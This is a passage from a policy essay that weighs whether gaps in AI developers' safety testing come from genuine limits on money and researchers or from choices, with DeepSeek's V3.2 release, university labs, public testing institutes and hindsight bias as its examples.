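A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue will find it very hard to show that money limits its research. It could easily pay for a $3 million test, and it has shown that it can move people and chips within weeks. It has also given outsiders little information to check a claim of shortage, and a Stanford University study cited by Mint suggested in late 2025 that AI companies were becoming more opaque. Anthropic's figures for a week in July are a partial exception. A large developer may still face other real constraints, such as a laboratory study that takes two months regardless of funding, or nuclear expertise that is secret. But the developer usually chooses the release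 date that makes two months too long.

DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released its V3.2 model in December 2025 and published the weights. The company said V3.2 came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the system card, the developer's description of the model and its testing, mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes this doubt easier to deal with, because a developer that has tested its model can publish the results.

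Any company able to train a model like DeepSeek's V3.2 can run published safety tests on it for a tiny fraction of the training cost, so omitting them would be a choice. DeepSeek might not have been able to afford months of attacks by human experts. Testing mattered more because DeepSeek published the weights, and users can easily strip the safeguards from an open model. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies still circulate although it was eventually withdrawn. According to Transformer, V3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. That makes the omission less harmful but doesn't excuse it, because a developer has to test a model to know that it is harmless. This evidence covers only one release, so it doesn't establish what DeepSeek does in general.

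A university group is the clearest case of constraint. For a group with ten researchers and $500,000 a year, retraining a $300 million model with one thing changed would take 600 years of funding. Such a group can do some of the needed research but not all of it. It also has fewer obligations if it only studies other people's models, because it has released nothing. If it publishes a modified model, it is responsible for the tests that its changes call for. When a developer refuses it the access a study needs, the developer has chosen to limit the group's research.

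A public testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, resembles the hospital in Durban. Its staff can fairly cite the limited budget ministers gave them if they can show that they set sensible priorities and asked for more money. Ministers can't cite that budget as an excuse without showing how they decided on the amount. They may have a good justification, since money for testing AI competes with money for dialysis, whereas a company's safety budget usually competes with its next product.

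### When the shortage is of researchers

The most plausible objection to this is that the field has plenty of money but lacks researchers. If a developer doubled its safety budget, it might only hire people away from other safety teams.

This weakens two of the ways of telling constraint from choice. A developer that tried hard might still fail for a year or more, and one that moved money after an incident might get no more research done. It does little to excuse a developer whose shortage has lasted longer than it takes to train people. Anthropic's November transfers also suggest that some of the missing researchers already worked there, on capability. Engineers from a pretraining team can help with monitoring and security fairly soon, though training them as virologists would take much longer.

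A developer could support the objection with its hiring records. If researchers are the bottleneck, the developer should have well-paid safety posts that it can't fill. If money or management is the bottleneck, it will have turned away qualified applicants or never advertised. Few developers have published such records.

Where AI agents can do the work, a developer can use compute to make up for a shortage of researchers, so the shortage may become a choice about how to divide its chips. Anthropic already uses thousands of agents for research and engineering. In its July figures, safety's share of compute was about twice as large for research that AI carried out itself as for research overall.

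It is uncertain how much safety research agents can automate. They are best suited to problems that someone has already described, such as making a model stop a known bad habit, because a program can check whether the habit is gone. Experienced people are still needed to decide what to look for and to judge whether a clean result means anything. Using a model to investigate similar models is also difficult, since a fault they share may go unnoticed. Automation therefore weakens the excuse of a limited budget most for routine testing, where it was already weakest, and least for the search for unknown risks.

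### When more spending might not help

Developers can also argue that more money would achieve little, which may well be true in places. A second run of the $3 million test, for example, would be worth less than a sixth of its price after a clean first result. But poor returns can only justify a choice not to spend; they don't show that the developer couldn't afford to. A developer that argues this way should be able to support its choice with estimates it made at the time. The argument is also more believable from a company that has done the cheap, basic tests.

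A related worry is that safety research speeds up capability. For example, a team that finds out why a model fails at long tasks may have shown its colleagues how to fix the problem. If so, a developer could reasonably decline to fund some alignment research. The worry applies much less to testing. Checking whether a model gives advice on poisons does little to make it better at chemistry, as long as nobody trains it on the answers.

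This objection also fails to support a company's claim that it lacked the money. A company that says it held back because the research was dangerous is describing a choice, so it can't also say that it would have done the research with more money. The objection does weaken any judgement based on the size of a safety budget, because money that moves into "safety" after an incident may pay for work that the company wanted for its next product anyway.

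### Hindsight

After an accident, almost every past budget looks like a choice, because someone can always find a party, a bonus or an abandoned project that cost more than the missing test. Hindsight most weakens arguments that treat money moved after an incident as evidence of choice, because those arguments begin with an accident. It also distorts the search for an earlier decision, since people who know the outcome will see a choice where people at the time saw none. It has much less effect on judgments about whether the developer would have succeeded had it tried to run the test, because later events don't change what staff and chips the company had.

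One protection against hindsight is to ask which kinds of test a developer ran, rather than whether it ran the particular test that would have caught the fault. An outsider can fairly ask why a developer had nobody testing for cyberattacks, but has less reason to ask why nobody tried one particular sentence. Another protection is to rely on documents from before the accident, such as rejected budget requests, which show what the people who set the budget knew at the time.

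The surest protection against hindsight bias is to ask about testing before anything has gone wrong. The National Research Council counted untested chemicals without waiting for each one to injure someone, and Transformer asked about DeepSeek's tests the week V3.2 came out. Nobody knew then whether the model would cause harm, so the outcome could not have made the missing tests look worse than they were.
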